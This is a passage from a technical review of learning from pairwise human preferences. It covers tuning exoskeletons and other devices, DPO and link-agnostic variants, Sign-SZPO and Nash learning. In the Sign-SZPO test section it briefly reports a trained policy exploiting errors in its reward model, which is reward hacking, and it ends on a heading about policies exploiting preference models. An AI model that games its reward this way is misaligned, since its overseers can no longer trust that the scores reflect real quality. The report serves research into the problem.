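Small budgets can work partly because the learner only needs to find the best setting, so it can abandon a poor region without measuring exactly how poor it is. In a simulation with two dials, Tucker and colleagues found that their method learned a sharp peak around the best setting and estimated the rest of the score inaccurately. Close to a smooth peak, the loss also grows only with the square of the distance from the peak, so halving that distance removes three-quarters of the loss.

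Learning more of the function does not guarantee a better recommendation. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods with 30 simulated comparisons, measuring how far the recommended setting fell short of the best and how often the method ranked two random settings correctly. On a spiky test function called Bukin6, EUBO ranked 78% of pairs correctly and its recommendation fell short by 0.126. A version of the paper's own method that ignored ties ranked 92% correctly, but its recommendation fell short by 0.155.

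In the worst case, though, finding the best point is about as hard as learning the whole function, because a narrow peak could be anywhere. A model that is accurate only near one peak cannot serve as a general reward model, since a policy in training may produce outputs far from that peak.

### Tuning exoskeletons by feel

In one experiment from their 2019 study, Tucker and colleagues tuned only step length for three people. After each trial, the wearer compared it with the previous one and could also ask for longer or shorter steps. The learner treated each such request as another comparison. After 20 trials, the search had settled on a slightly different step length for each person, and the wearers ranked three gaits without knowing which was which.

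As the number of dials grew, computation became a problem before feedback did, because the 2019 method kept a belief about every setting on a grid. Ten levels for each of six dials give a million settings. Tucker and colleagues solved this in 2020 by searching along one random line at a time. Each line passed through the best setting found so far, and the learner updated its belief only for points on that line and settings already tried. In simulations with six dials, the search reached high scores in about 20 trials when the simulated user also suggested improvements. The researchers then used it with six people. Most of them preferred gaits with good balance in motion, while one person's choices fitted a measure of balance at rest.

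Liu and colleagues tuned six parameters for five healthy people, using 20 comparisons at each of three walking speeds. A session took about 21 minutes, including a final check in which wearers compared the recommended setting with random ones. They chose the recommended setting 90.7% of the time, and when they chose a random one instead, the two settings were usually similar.

That check is easy to pass. With 20 comparisons and error-free answers, a person could try 21 random settings, keeping the favourite after each comparison. The final favourite would beat a new random setting 21 times in 22, or about 95% of the time. Real answers contain errors, so 90.7% may be close to the highest figure possible, but the check cannot show that the search did better than trying settings at random.

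People can also search without an algorithm. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 people a remote control for four timing dials and let them stop when they were satisfied. Participants took 10.9 minutes on average and tried a median of 30.5 settings. Walking with their chosen settings took 16.6% less energy than with the motors providing no assistance. Shifting any one timing by up to 8% of a stride made no significant difference to the energy saved, which suggests a broad, flat peak, at least for energy use. Liu and colleagues used a different device and different dials, so the two studies do not show which approach is faster.

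In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025), each wearer made 12 comparisons, rested, and then made another round to check the result. Such checks matter because there is no official comfort score to test a recommendation against.

### Ties and costly candidates

The standard method forces a person to pick a winner even when two options feel the same. Erarslan and colleagues added a threshold, called the just-noticeable difference, below which the person reports a tie. The person perceives the true gap between the options plus some random noise, and picks the option that seems better only if this perceived gap is larger than the threshold. The learner estimates the threshold from the answers. In simulations, EUBO gave the best recommendations when there were no ties, but modelling ties gave better ones once ties made up about a tenth of answers.

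Allowing ties made a much larger difference in *Beyond Scalar Objectives* (Bulanadi, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a microscopy study in which a learner used comparisons to decide where on a material to measure next. The researchers tested it on existing data with a known correct ranking. Without ties, the correlation between the learned and correct rankings stayed near 0.1, where 1 is perfect agreement. With ties, it rose to about 0.8 after 20 rounds of three comparisons each. In many pairs, the two options were equally uninformative, and forcing a choice between them misled the learner. Letting experts mark how confident they were did not help much on its own.

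Producing the options can take as much time as judging them. Erarslan and colleagues worked with a machine that turns plant protein into a meat substitute. A new setting took 5 to 10 minutes to produce a sample, and the operator had to judge the sample while it was warm. The operator therefore compared each sample only with the one before it, which halved the number of new samples needed per comparison. Three operators each tuned temperature, water flow and screw speed over 30 rounds. All three found the recommended product good enough for the next stage of research. They then tried one to four times to improve on it by hand and preferred none of the results. The study had no control group, so it shows that the method is practical, but not that it beats an experienced operator.

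### Borrowing from earlier users

A new search wastes its first questions on settings that most people dislike. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2025) used choices made by earlier people to avoid this. Participants adjusted photographs to fit a theme such as "warm" or "cold", using 12 dials for brightness, contrast and colour. In each round a participant chose the best of 25 versions, and each choice can carry as much information as 4.6 yes-or-no answers.

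The learner kept a separate Gaussian process for each earlier search. It gave more weight to those whose predictions agreed with the new person's choices, and reduced the influence of all of them as the search went on. The study had three groups of 12 participants.

| Group | Rounds until satisfied | Searches that satisfied within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier data | 9.54 | 77% |
| Earlier data, same themes | 5.86 | 97% |
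| Earlier data, different themes | 7.41 | 96% |

The averages leave out failed searches, so they understate the benefit. However, the saving depends on data that has already been collected. The first group made 2,880 choices, and each later search on the same themes saved 3.68 rounds on average. If the researchers had collected those choices only for this purpose, they would have needed about 780 later searches to save as many rounds as the first group made choices. Participants also judged for themselves when a picture was satisfactory, which is an easier standard to meet than finding the best one.

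### From a dozen dials to a language model

A language model's output has far more features than an exoskeleton has settings. One option is to search a generator's inputs instead of its outputs. *Random rotational embedding Bayesian optimization for human-in-the-loop personalized music generation* did this with a music generator, using a technique designed for the generator's high-dimensional input space. In an experiment with 16 people, those who used the personalised system found or refined favourite songs more often than those who didn't.

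Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, tried to add careful choice of questions to the standard method for training language models from human feedback. A Gaussian process was impractical because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of comparisons, and on a test function with ten inputs it ran out of memory after 650. They replaced it with an ordinary reward model and estimated uncertainty only for the network's last layer, which has about 512 parameters. The learner then selected pairs of responses that were promising, uncertain or both.

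Cercola and colleagues tested this on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using another model instead of people to judge the responses. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model predicted the judge's choice on new prompts 59.7% of the time, compared with 56.1% when the pairs were chosen at random. Guessing would give 50%. The test used only 500 prompts and three training runs, so the gap could partly reflect chance. With 3,500 comparisons the gap was larger, at 63.5% against 54.9%, but this came from a single run. They did not measure whether the language model itself improved.

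Choosing informative questions does not always help, either. Christiano and colleagues selected clips on which several reward models disagreed, and this made the results worse on some tasks. The language-model experiment also used selected questions, but without the small set of adjustable settings, and it took well over a thousand comparisons to improve prediction modestly.

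## Training a model without knowing how scores turn into choices

A language model has far too many parameters to search over directly, so engineers usually collect a set of comparisons and train the policy on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by assuming a logistic link. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) trains on the same comparisons but leaves the link unknown. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying) also leaves it unknown, but collects new comparisons at every step of training. Both methods still assume a single score, but they assume little more about the link than that a larger score gap makes people more likely to pick the better output.

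### Direct preference optimisation with a known link

Taking logarithms of the standard recipe's formula for the best policy gives

log(policy probability / reference probability) = s/β − log Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The left-hand side, the log-ratio, measures how far the policy has raised or lowered an output's probability. Computing Z for a language model would mean adding up over every possible response. However, Z is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it cancels in a comparison:

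s(A) − s(B) = β × (log-ratio of A − log-ratio of B)

In the earlier example with β = 1, the best policy raised the probability of A from 50% to 73%. The log-ratios are 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B, and their difference is 1, the true score gap.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) put the right-hand side of this formula into the Bradley–Terry model. The policy itself then predicts each human pick, and training adjusts the policy to make the actual picks more likely. The method performed as well as or better than the usual recipe with almost no tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that the method is simpler to implement and more stable to train.

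A log-ratio measures how much a response's probability has changed relative to the reference, not how probable the response is. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that a policy can favour the preferred response more strongly than the reference did while making both responses less likely. A model that fits the comparisons well therefore may not write better responses.

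### How a wrong link distorts the fit

Suppose responses A, B and C score 6, 3 and 0, and people answer at random 10% of the time and otherwise choose according to the logistic curve. They then pick A over B 90.7% of the time, B over C equally often, and A over C 94.8% of the time. A model that assumes a purely logistic link would infer score gaps of 2.28, 2.28 and 2.90 from these percentages. But the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, which is 4.56, so no set of scores can fit all three percentages under that link, even though people chose using a single set of scores.

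Wills and colleagues proved that a score can reproduce the choices exactly under the logistic link only if the gaps are consistent in this way for every three responses. They also derived a limit on DPO's error with separate terms for the network's limited flexibility, the inconsistent gaps and the finite sample. A larger network can make the first term as small as desired but does not change the inconsistency. Choices can fail the consistency check either because the link is wrong or because no single score exists, so a failure does not identify the cause.

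The scores that training settles on also depend on which pairs people compared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training matches the true choice probabilities as closely as it can, measured by KL distance, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In the example, the true gap between A and C is 6. Training estimates it as 2.90 if people compare only A with C, 3.89 if they compare all three pairs equally often, and 4.56 if they compare only A with B and B with C. Two projects could therefore ask the same people about the same responses and learn different scores because they chose the pairs differently.

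The harm to the trained policy can be much smaller than these figures suggest. Suppose every prompt has two possible responses, and the reference policy produces them equally often. The responses are 6 points apart on half of the prompts and 2.5 points apart on the rest. The engineer allows an average KL distance of 0.2 from the reference policy. With the true scores, the best policy produces the better response 88% of the time where the gap is 6 and 69% of the time where it is 2.5, which raises the average true score by 1.38 points. If 10% of answers are random, the logistic fit shrinks the gaps to 2.9 and 2.0. The policy trained on the fitted scores then produces the better response 84% and 76% of the time, which raises the average true score by 1.35 points.

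In this case, using the wrong link reduces the improvement by only 2%. The policy still favours the better response on every prompt, but it changes too little where the gap is large and too much where it is small. The same kind of error did more harm in the earlier example of choosing between two finished policies, where a modest error in the estimates reversed the decision.

### One number and an unknown curve

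Kallus, a researcher at Netflix and Cornell University, starts from the same formula for the best policy but writes the probability of a pick as

P(A over B) = F(s(A) − s(B))

where F is an unknown rising curve. Substituting the log-ratios gives

P(A over B) = F(β × t), where t = log-ratio of A − log-ratio of B

Because F is unknown, we can fold β into it and write the probability of a pick as G(t), where G is another unknown curve. The prompt and the two responses affect this probability only through t, a single number that an engineer can compute from the policy and the reference policy. Econometricians call this a single-index model, and t is the index.

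This step replaces an assumption about people with the assumption that some setting of the policy network reproduces the best policy exactly. If no setting does, people's choices still follow a single curve, but the network cannot produce the correct index. Each of Kallus's learners should then approach its own closest fit, and the proofs do not cover how good the resulting policy would be.

The unknown curve also leaves the scale of the index undetermined. If every index value t doubles and the curve stretches to match, the predicted choices stay the same. Kallus therefore replaces the penalty β with a fixed budget for the average KL distance. After training, the engineer multiplies the index by the factor that makes the policy's average KL distance equal the budget. Finding this factor requires a sample of prompts but no further judgements.

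### Why a third response helps

If the curve that turns score gaps into choices is unknown, the relative sizes of the gaps could be unknown too, not just their overall scale. Suppose people pick the better response 70% of the time on one prompt and 84% of the time on another. The score gap between the two responses is larger on the second prompt, but it could be slightly larger or ten times as large, depending on the curve. The engineer needs to know which, because the best policy changes more on prompts where the gap is larger.

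Suppose one prompt has three possible responses, and people pick A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 84% of the time. If the curve is strictly rising, equal percentages mean equal gaps. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two, so a rate of 84% corresponds to twice the gap of a 70% rate, whatever the shape of the curve.

Kallus's Theorem 3 generalises this argument. If the possible responses produce enough triples with gaps of different sizes, multiplying the index by a constant is the only transformation that keeps all the sums correct. The KL budget then fixes the constant. With only two possible responses per prompt, there are no sums to check.

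People still judge two responses at a time, and nobody has to judge all three pairs in a triple. The sampling process only has to have some chance of drawing each of those pairs. In practice, the policy network has to generalize from one prompt to others.

### Three learners

Kallus adapted three methods that econometricians had developed for much simpler models between 1983 and 1993.

The first, PSPO, fits the curve and the policy together. For a given policy, it sorts the comparisons by t and finds the rising curve that best predicts the picks. Suppose four comparisons have t values of −1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and people picked B, A, B and A. The picks at 0.2 and 0.5 are in the wrong order for a rising curve, so the fit averages them, and the estimated probabilities of picking A are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The learner then adjusts the policy and repeats these steps. Kallus proved that this method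 approaches the best policy as data accumulate, but did not prove how quickly. Training can also be difficult because the fitted curve consists of flat steps, so a small change to the policy often leaves the fit unchanged.

OSPO estimates the curve by local averaging. It predicts the pick at a particular t from how often people picked A in other comparisons with a similar t, then trains the policy using the estimated curve. The method is designed so that errors in the curve have only a second-order effect on the policy, which means that halving the error cuts its effect to roughly a quarter. If the curve is smooth enough, the policy's error shrinks at the same rate as it would if the link were known. However, the estimated curve can fall as well as rise, so a policy that favors bad responses can fit the data as well as one that favors good ones. After training, the engineer checks whether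 people picked A more often when t was high, and reverses the index if they did not.

RSPO avoids estimating the curve. If the curve rises, comparisons that A won should generally have a higher t than comparisons that A lost. The learner looks at pairs of comparisons, one of each kind, and maximises the share that are in the right order. A count of correct orderings changes in jumps, so the practical version replaces it with a smooth penalty. If tᵢ is the index of comparison i with the winner placed first, and β is 1, the two penalties are

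DPO: log(1 + exp(−tᵢ))

practical RSPO: log(1 + exp(−tᵢ − tⱼ))

where j is another comparison. The practical version is therefore very close to DPO, and needs no extra labels because it reuses the same comparisons in many pairs. But the smooth penalty brings back a logistic curve, and Kallus's main guarantee covers only the exact count.

For simple classes of policy, the proven upper bounds on error for OSPO and exact RSPO both shrink roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. For one richer class, OSPO's bound shrinks as n^(−1/4) and RSPO's as n^(−1/12), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons with OSPO and 4,096 times as many with RSPO. These are worst-case guarantees, and the two methods may differ much less in practice.

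A learner could also check only whether each pick matches the sign of t. This would tolerate choice noise that varies between questions, a problem covered in the section on Chatbot Arena, but it generally could not recover the relative sizes of the gaps for flexible policies.

### Tests on simulated choices

Kallus tested the learners with simulated judges, which made it possible to change the link while keeping the true score fixed. In the first experiment, each prompt was a list of 20 random numbers with ten possible responses, and the reference policy chose among the responses at random. The learners trained on 1,000 comparisons, and Kallus repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The link was

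0.5 × σ(4(u − c)) + 0.5 × σ(4(u + c))

where u is the score gap, σ is the logistic curve and c ranges from 0 to 1.5. It describes a population in which half of the judges favour the first response by c points and the other half favour the second. When c is 0, the link is logistic and judges pick a response that is 1 point better 98% of the time. When c is 1.5, they pick it only 56% of the time, but they still pick a response that is 2 points better 94% of the time.

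All the methods did well under the logistic link. As c grew, DPO got steadily worse. The practical version of RSPO held up under small departures from the logistic curve but got worse under larger ones. PSPO did less well overall, though its results barely changed with c. OSPO had the highest average score at every value of c.

This kind of link can lead DPO to a worse policy. Suppose responses are 1 point apart on half of the prompts and 2 points apart on the rest. At c = 1.5, the logistic fit estimates these gaps as 0.24 and 2.76, so the larger gap appears more than 11 times as large as the smaller one instead of twice as large. With a KL budget of 0.2, DPO would then gain about 8% less than the best policy, even with unlimited data. That is four times the relative loss in the example with 10% random answers.

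Kallus's second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset for training on feedback. The reference policy wrote two responses to each prompt. A Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model supplied the true scores, and a program simulated the picks using the same family of links. As before, the methods performed similarly under the logistic link, and DPO got worse as the link moved away from it. The new methods held up better, but their ranking differed from the first experiment. OSPO and PSPO were noisy and unstable, while the practical version of RSPO was the most stable of the three.

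In this small second test, each method made only 25 updates to the policy, and Kallus averaged four runs, each evaluated on 64 prompts drawn from the training data. PSPO and OSPO also needed 5% of the logistic curve mixed in to train smoothly. Kallus presents the results as an illustration of the theory. They support the claim that a wrong link can harm DPO, but they do not show how far human choices depart from the logistic curve, since no people took part.

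### Improving a policy by majority vote

DPO and Kallus's learners both depend on the formula for the best policy. Zhang and Ying note that this formula does not always hold when the environment adds its own randomness, such as wind pushing a robot off course. They make small changes to the policy and ask a judge whether the changes help.

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, first did this with a known link. Their earlier method, ZPG, shifts the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction and has several judges compare the shifted policy's results with the original's. It then uses the link to convert the share of votes into a score gap, which determines the size of the next step. If 75 of 100 judges prefer the shifted version, the logistic link gives a gap of 1.1. A different link would give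 a different gap and so a different step.

Sign-SZPO uses only the direction of the vote. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a random direction v and create a second version of the policy with parameters θ + μv, where θ is the current parameters and μ is a small distance.
2. Have each version produce a batch of D outputs, and ask the judge which batch is better on average. Repeat this N times with new batches.
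3. Take a majority vote over the N answers.
4. If the shifted version wins, change θ by αv, where α is the step size. If it loses, change θ by −αv.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, and its average score rises by 3 for each unit of the first and by 1 for each unit of the second. Moving in the direction (1, −2) raises the score by 1, so a correct vote moves the policy that way. Moving in the direction (−1, 1) lowers the score by 2, so a correct vote moves the policy the opposite way, which raises the score by 2. As long as the steps are small, every correct vote improves the policy, although rarely in the direction that raises the score fastest.

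### The guarantee in numbers of judgements

Zhang and Ying measured progress by the slope of the average score, which shows how much a small change to the parameters could still improve the policy. After T rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected slope is at most

√d × [√(H/T) + 1/(√k × N^(1/4)) + √ε]

Here d is the number of parameters, H is the length of each run, and k is the steepness of the link at a gap of zero. The last term, ε, is the smallest difference in average score that comparisons of batches of size D can reliably detect. A slope of zero means no small change would help, so the policy may have reached a local peak instead of the best policy overall.

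The middle term is the voting error. A vote among N answers can reveal a preference that differs from 50% by at least about 1/√N, so the smallest detectable score gap is about 1/(k√N). A larger shift μ would produce bigger gaps but make the vote less informative about the slope at the current policy. The μ that best balances these effects gives an error proportional to the square root of the smallest detectable gap, so N appears to the power of 1/4.

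As a result, halving the voting error takes 16 times as many comparisons per round, and halving the first term takes four times as many rounds, so halving both takes 64 times as many comparisons in total. At the crowd-worker price of $1.30 per comparison, a run with 100 comparisons in each of 1,000 rounds would cost $130,000, and halving both terms would raise that to about $8.3 million. The proven limit on √ε falls only as D^(−1/4), so halving it too would take batches 16 times as large. The guarantee is for the worst case, and Zhang and Ying expect practical problems to be easier.

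The steepness k also shows that uninformative answers remain a problem even when the link is left unknown. In Kallus's first experiment, the link has a steepness at zero of 1 when c is 0, but only about 0.01 when c is 1.5. For very small gaps, a vote would need about 10,000 times as many comparisons at c = 1.5 to be equally reliable. The flatter link also slightly reduced PSPO's performance, because PSPO's curve can adapt to the link but cannot recover information that the picks do not contain.

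### When the majority prefers the worse policy

A majority vote can also favour the wrong policy, because the policy that wins more often can have the lower average score. In an example from Zhang and Ying, one policy always scores 1. Another scores 2 with probability q, and otherwise has a 20% chance of scoring 5 and an 80% chance of scoring 0. The second policy has the higher average, 1 + q. But if q is 0.25, a judge who always picks the better outcome will prefer it only 40% of the time, so adding more votes makes the majority more likely to choose the first policy.

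Larger batches help because the judge compares averages. With batches of ten, the same judge would prefer the gambling policy about 65% of the time. But a person would have to read 20 outputs to give one answer. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to combine large batches accurately.

More precise judges are not always better here. With a judge who never errs, the gambling policy wins most comparisons only if q is above 0.375, but the threshold falls to 0.277 with a logistic link. A link that is linear over the whole range of gaps removes the problem, because the average win probability then depends only on the average score gap.

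### Tests with 101 simulated judges

Zhang and Ying tested Sign-SZPO on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Each policy had about 6,000 parameters and was first trained to imitate 30 expert runs. In each of 1,000 rounds, 101 simulated judges compared one run from the current policy with one from the shifted policy. The judges used either a logistic link or a linear link limited to values from 0 to 1. ZPG, online DPO and the reward-model method assumed the logistic link in both cases. The table shows the average final score over 50 repetitions.

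| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then policy training | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

When the judges switched to the linear link, ZPG lost 22% of its score on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper. Sign-SZPO lost 3% and 2%, both within statistical uncertainty. ZPG still learned useful behaviour because a wrong link changed the size of its steps but not their direction. It performed slightly better than Sign-SZPO when its assumed link was correct.

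The switch changed the link's steepness as well as its shape. At a gap of zero, the linear link was two-thirds as steep as the logistic one for HalfCheetah and four-fifths as steep for Hopper, so the judges gave less information about close comparisons. Some of ZPG's loss may come from this, although Sign-SZPO faced the same judges. The training method mattered far more than the link. Even with the correct link, the reward-model method scored only 9 on HalfCheetah, because the policy exploited errors in the reward model.

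Each run used 101,000 simulated judgements. The same number of human judgements would cost about $131,000 at $1.30 each. The physical simulations had little randomness, so one pair of runs per round was enough. In a separate test on a 5 × 5 grid where random disturbances often changed the policy's moves, Zhang and Ying collected 1,000 runs between updates. Sign-SZPO nearly matched the best methods under the logistic link and learned faster than ZPG under the linear one.

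### Two targets and their cost in labels

Kallus's learners estimate an index that gives the relative sizes of score gaps and use the KL budget to turn it into a policy, while Sign-SZPO estimates only whether one small change improves the policy.

| Method | Surrogate target | Source of comparisons | Comparisons in main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Score gaps under a logistic link | Stored set | 1,000 and 5,000 |
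| Kallus's learners | Score gaps up to a common scale | Stored set | 1,000 and 5,000 |
| Sign-SZPO | Sign of the improvement from one change | New outputs every round | 101,000 |

The numbers come from different tasks, so they are only a rough guide to how many labels each method needs. But Sign-SZPO can be expected to need more, because it reduces all the answers in a round to a single direction, and a vote about one change gives little information about the next. Kallus's learners can reuse every stored comparison throughout training. An engineer who already has data for DPO can try them without collecting new judgements, whereas Sign-SZPO requires judges to remain available during training. But Sign-SZPO also works in environments where the formula for the best policy fails.

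Both methods assume less than Bradley–Terry but more than strong stochastic transitivity. For example, neither guarantee covers the four-car table, because no score and link can produce it. Raheja and Pochhi report that real preferences violate the assumption that choices depend only on score differences. Both methods also require the same link for all people and questions. If people judge short answers carefully and long ones carelessly, the same score gap will produce different choice probabilities. Sign-SZPO uses only the direction of the vote, so it may tolerate some of this variation, but its guarantee does not cover it. Neither method covers preferences that no single score can describe, which win-rate methods address.

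## Aiming for a win rate when no single score exists

Nash learning from human feedback does not assume that every output has a score. Instead, it looks for a policy with a win rate of at least half against any other policy, meaning that people pick its outputs at least half the time. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) developed the method for language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. People still give feedback by choosing the better of two outputs.

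### A probability for every pair

The method starts from a general preference function, which takes a prompt and two outputs and gives the probability that a randomly chosen person picks the first output over the second. The only requirement is that the probabilities for A over B and for B over A add up to one. Unlike stochastic transitivity, this requirement does not imply any ranking of the outputs.

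Preferences can therefore form a cycle. Suppose people pick A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. If a larger score makes an output more likely to win, the scores would have to satisfy

s(A) > s(B) > s(C) > s(A)

which is impossible. If people compare the three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three outputs the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Each prediction is wrong by 10 percentage points, and more judgements do not help.

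A population can produce this cycle even if no individual is inconsistent. Suppose 20% of people rank the outputs A, B, C, another 20% rank them B, C, A, and another 20% rank them C, A, B. If the other 40% have no preference and pick at random, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time.

### The mixture that no policy beats

In this cycle, a policy that always produces A loses to C 60% of the time, and the other two outputs have the same weakness. A policy that produces each output a third of the time has no such weakness. Its win rate against A is

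(1/3) × 50% + (1/3) × 40% + (1/3) × 60% = 50%

The same sum gives 50% against B and against C, so no mixture of the three can beat it either.

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) named such a mixture a von Neumann winner, after the mathematician John von Neumann, whose 1928 theorem about two-player games implies that one always exists. In the game considered here, two players each choose a mixture of outputs, and each player's payoff is their win rate against the other. By the theorem, each player has a mixture that guarantees a certain payoff whatever the other does, and neither can guarantee more. Because both players choose from the same outputs, that payoff must be 50%. When both play such mixtures, neither can gain by changing. This is a Nash equilibrium, which gives the training method its name. If one output beats every other, the von Neumann winner produces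 that output every time.

Dudík and colleagues also point out that duplicates do not affect a von Neumann winner. Suppose people pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 75% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley–Terry scores put A first, because its average win rate is 60% and B's is 57.5%. Adding a copy of C raises B's average to 63% and leaves A's at 60%, so B gets the highest score. A is still the von Neumann winner because it beats every other output. Fitted scores also depend on which pairs people happened to compare but, as Munos and colleagues point out, the true probability that people prefer one given output to another does not.

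The von Neumann winner also changes gradually when preferences change. If C's win rate over A falls from 60% to 59%, the new winner produces A and C 34.5% of the time each and B 31%. A now has the highest average win rate by half a point, so the standard recipe with almost no KL penalty would produce A nearly every time, although C still beats A. A stronger penalty prevents this jump. With β = 1 and an even reference policy, the standard recipe would produce A only 33.8% of the time.

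### Training a policy against itself

Munos and colleagues first train a preference model, a network that reads a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that people pick the first. The policy then writes a response, an opponent writes another, and the preference model compares them. If the estimate is above 50%, training makes the policy's response more likely, and if it is below 50%, less likely. With the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the policy maximises

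win rate − τ × (policy's KL distance) + τ × (opponent's KL distance)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty, as β does in the standard recipe. The opponent minimises the same quantity. This version of the game has exactly one equilibrium.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proved that the policy can be its own opponent, with no need for a second network. Two copies that start identical and follow the same learning rule receive the same updates, so they stay identical and one copy can play both sides. In the paper's method, the policy produces several outputs, a judge compares every pair, and each output's reward is its share of wins. With four outputs, for example, one that beats two of the other three gets a reward of 2/3.

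But self-play may never settle on one policy. If the policy produces A too often, C wins most of its comparisons, so training makes C more common. Then B starts to win, and then A again. The average of all the policies along the way approaches the von Neumann winner, but storing and running many versions of a language model takes a lot of memory and compute.

Nash-MD, an algorithm by Munos and colleagues, avoids this by using a blend of the current and reference policies as the opponent. They proved that the latest policy then approaches the equilibrium by itself, with a KL distance of at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps. For their main experiment, with τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, this bound is 12.5, about 18 times the KL distance between a coin flip and always choosing one side. The proof also assumes exact updates to a table of probabilities, which a neural network only approximates.

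*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends Nash learning and self-play to diffusion models, a common type of image generator.

### Win rates against the standard recipe

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model of the same size on 92,820 human comparisons, which would cost about $121,000 at $1.30 each. A larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, then judged each pair of trained policies against each other 2,000 times, which gives a margin of error of up to 2.3 percentage points.

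| Opponent during training | Win rate against the standard recipe |
|---|---|
| Current policy (self-play) | 48.9% |
| Blend with 12.5% weight on the reference | 59.8% |
| Blend with 25% | 51.9% |
| Blend with 37.5% | 56.1% |
| Blend with 50% | 50.1% |
| Blend with 62.5% | 43.6% |
| Blend with 75% | 28.4% |
| Reference policy only | 14.8% |

The best figure, 59.8%, comes from one of 12 versions of Nash learning, and only two of the 12 beat the standard recipe by more than the margin of error. The best version also beat all 13 other policies tested, so it would have come first in an ordinary ranking too. The experiment therefore does not show that cycles in people's preferences caused the gain. Munos and colleagues say they wanted to show how the method works in practice, not to prove it superior.

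Swamy and colleagues tested cyclic preferences using simulated robots and judges. When the judges' preferences combined those of several groups and formed a cycle, the reward-model method always produced a single behaviour, while self-play consistently found the right mixture. Self-play also needed fewer comparisons than the reward-model method when a true score existed, and did about as well when the judges' answers were noisy.

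In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test on a current chat benchmark. They reimplemented Direct Nash Optimization, which trains a policy to raise its win rate against its own earlier outputs. After three rounds, the length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. A language model, GPT-4o, again replaced human judges. It also supplied the training ratings and wrote some of the candidate responses. When a larger Llama model did the rating and writing instead, the gain fell from 13.6 points to 8.4. The larger Llama may have provided worse training data, or GPT-4o may favour models trained on its own outputs.

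The practical version of this method is also much less general than the theory. Comparing every pair of responses would take a lot of computation, so the rating model gives each response a score, and training uses pairs whose scores are far apart. Scores on a single scale cannot form a cycle, so the training pairs drawn from responses rated together never contain one.

### The preference function is also an estimate

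A general preference function can represent any pattern of choices, but nobody knows the true function for real people. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical overview, describes the usual solution of choosing a family of functions with adjustable parameters and fitting it to the comparisons. The family is normally a neural network, as it is for a reward model. Unlike a reward model, this network takes two responses as input at once, so it can learn a cycle if the data contain enough evidence of one.

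The large number of pairs makes this harder. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) compares the two approaches in a simple case where a score exists and the link is a known straight line. With 100 responses and 100 judgements per pair, its formulas limit the largest error, at 95% confidence, to 4 percentage points when the estimate uses scores and 25 points when it treats each pair separately. In general, the limit for separate pairs is larger by a factor of about the square root of the number of responses.

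This comparison favours scores because it assumes they exist. In the 60% cycle, a score-based estimate stays 10 points off no matter how many judgements are collected. But with 100 responses, guaranteeing an error below 10 points without scores would take about 610 judgements per pair, or three million in total.

A neural network needs far fewer judgements because it can apply what it learns from one pair to similar pairs. In Munos and colleagues' experiment, the preference model predicted people's choices correctly 78% of the time and the reward model 76%, so the extra flexibility did not reduce accuracy. The small difference suggests that a score explained most of what either network could learn from that dataset.

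Nash learning treats the estimate as exact, so a policy can concentrate on a response whose lead may be noise. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) call this a "fragile consensus" in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*. Suppose 100 people compare two responses and 51 pick A. The true share who prefer A could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 61%. Without a KL penalty, Nash learning would always produce A, which guarantees a win rate of only 41% across that range. Producing A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time guarantees 45%.

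Ahmed and colleagues train the policy to maximise its worst-case win rate over all preference functions close to the estimate. Solving this problem exactly can be intractable, so they optimise an easier lower bound. With other language models as judges, the resulting summaries beat those from Nash-MD in five of six tests. The engineer still has to decide how far the true preferences might be from the estimate.

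### Policies that exploit the preference model

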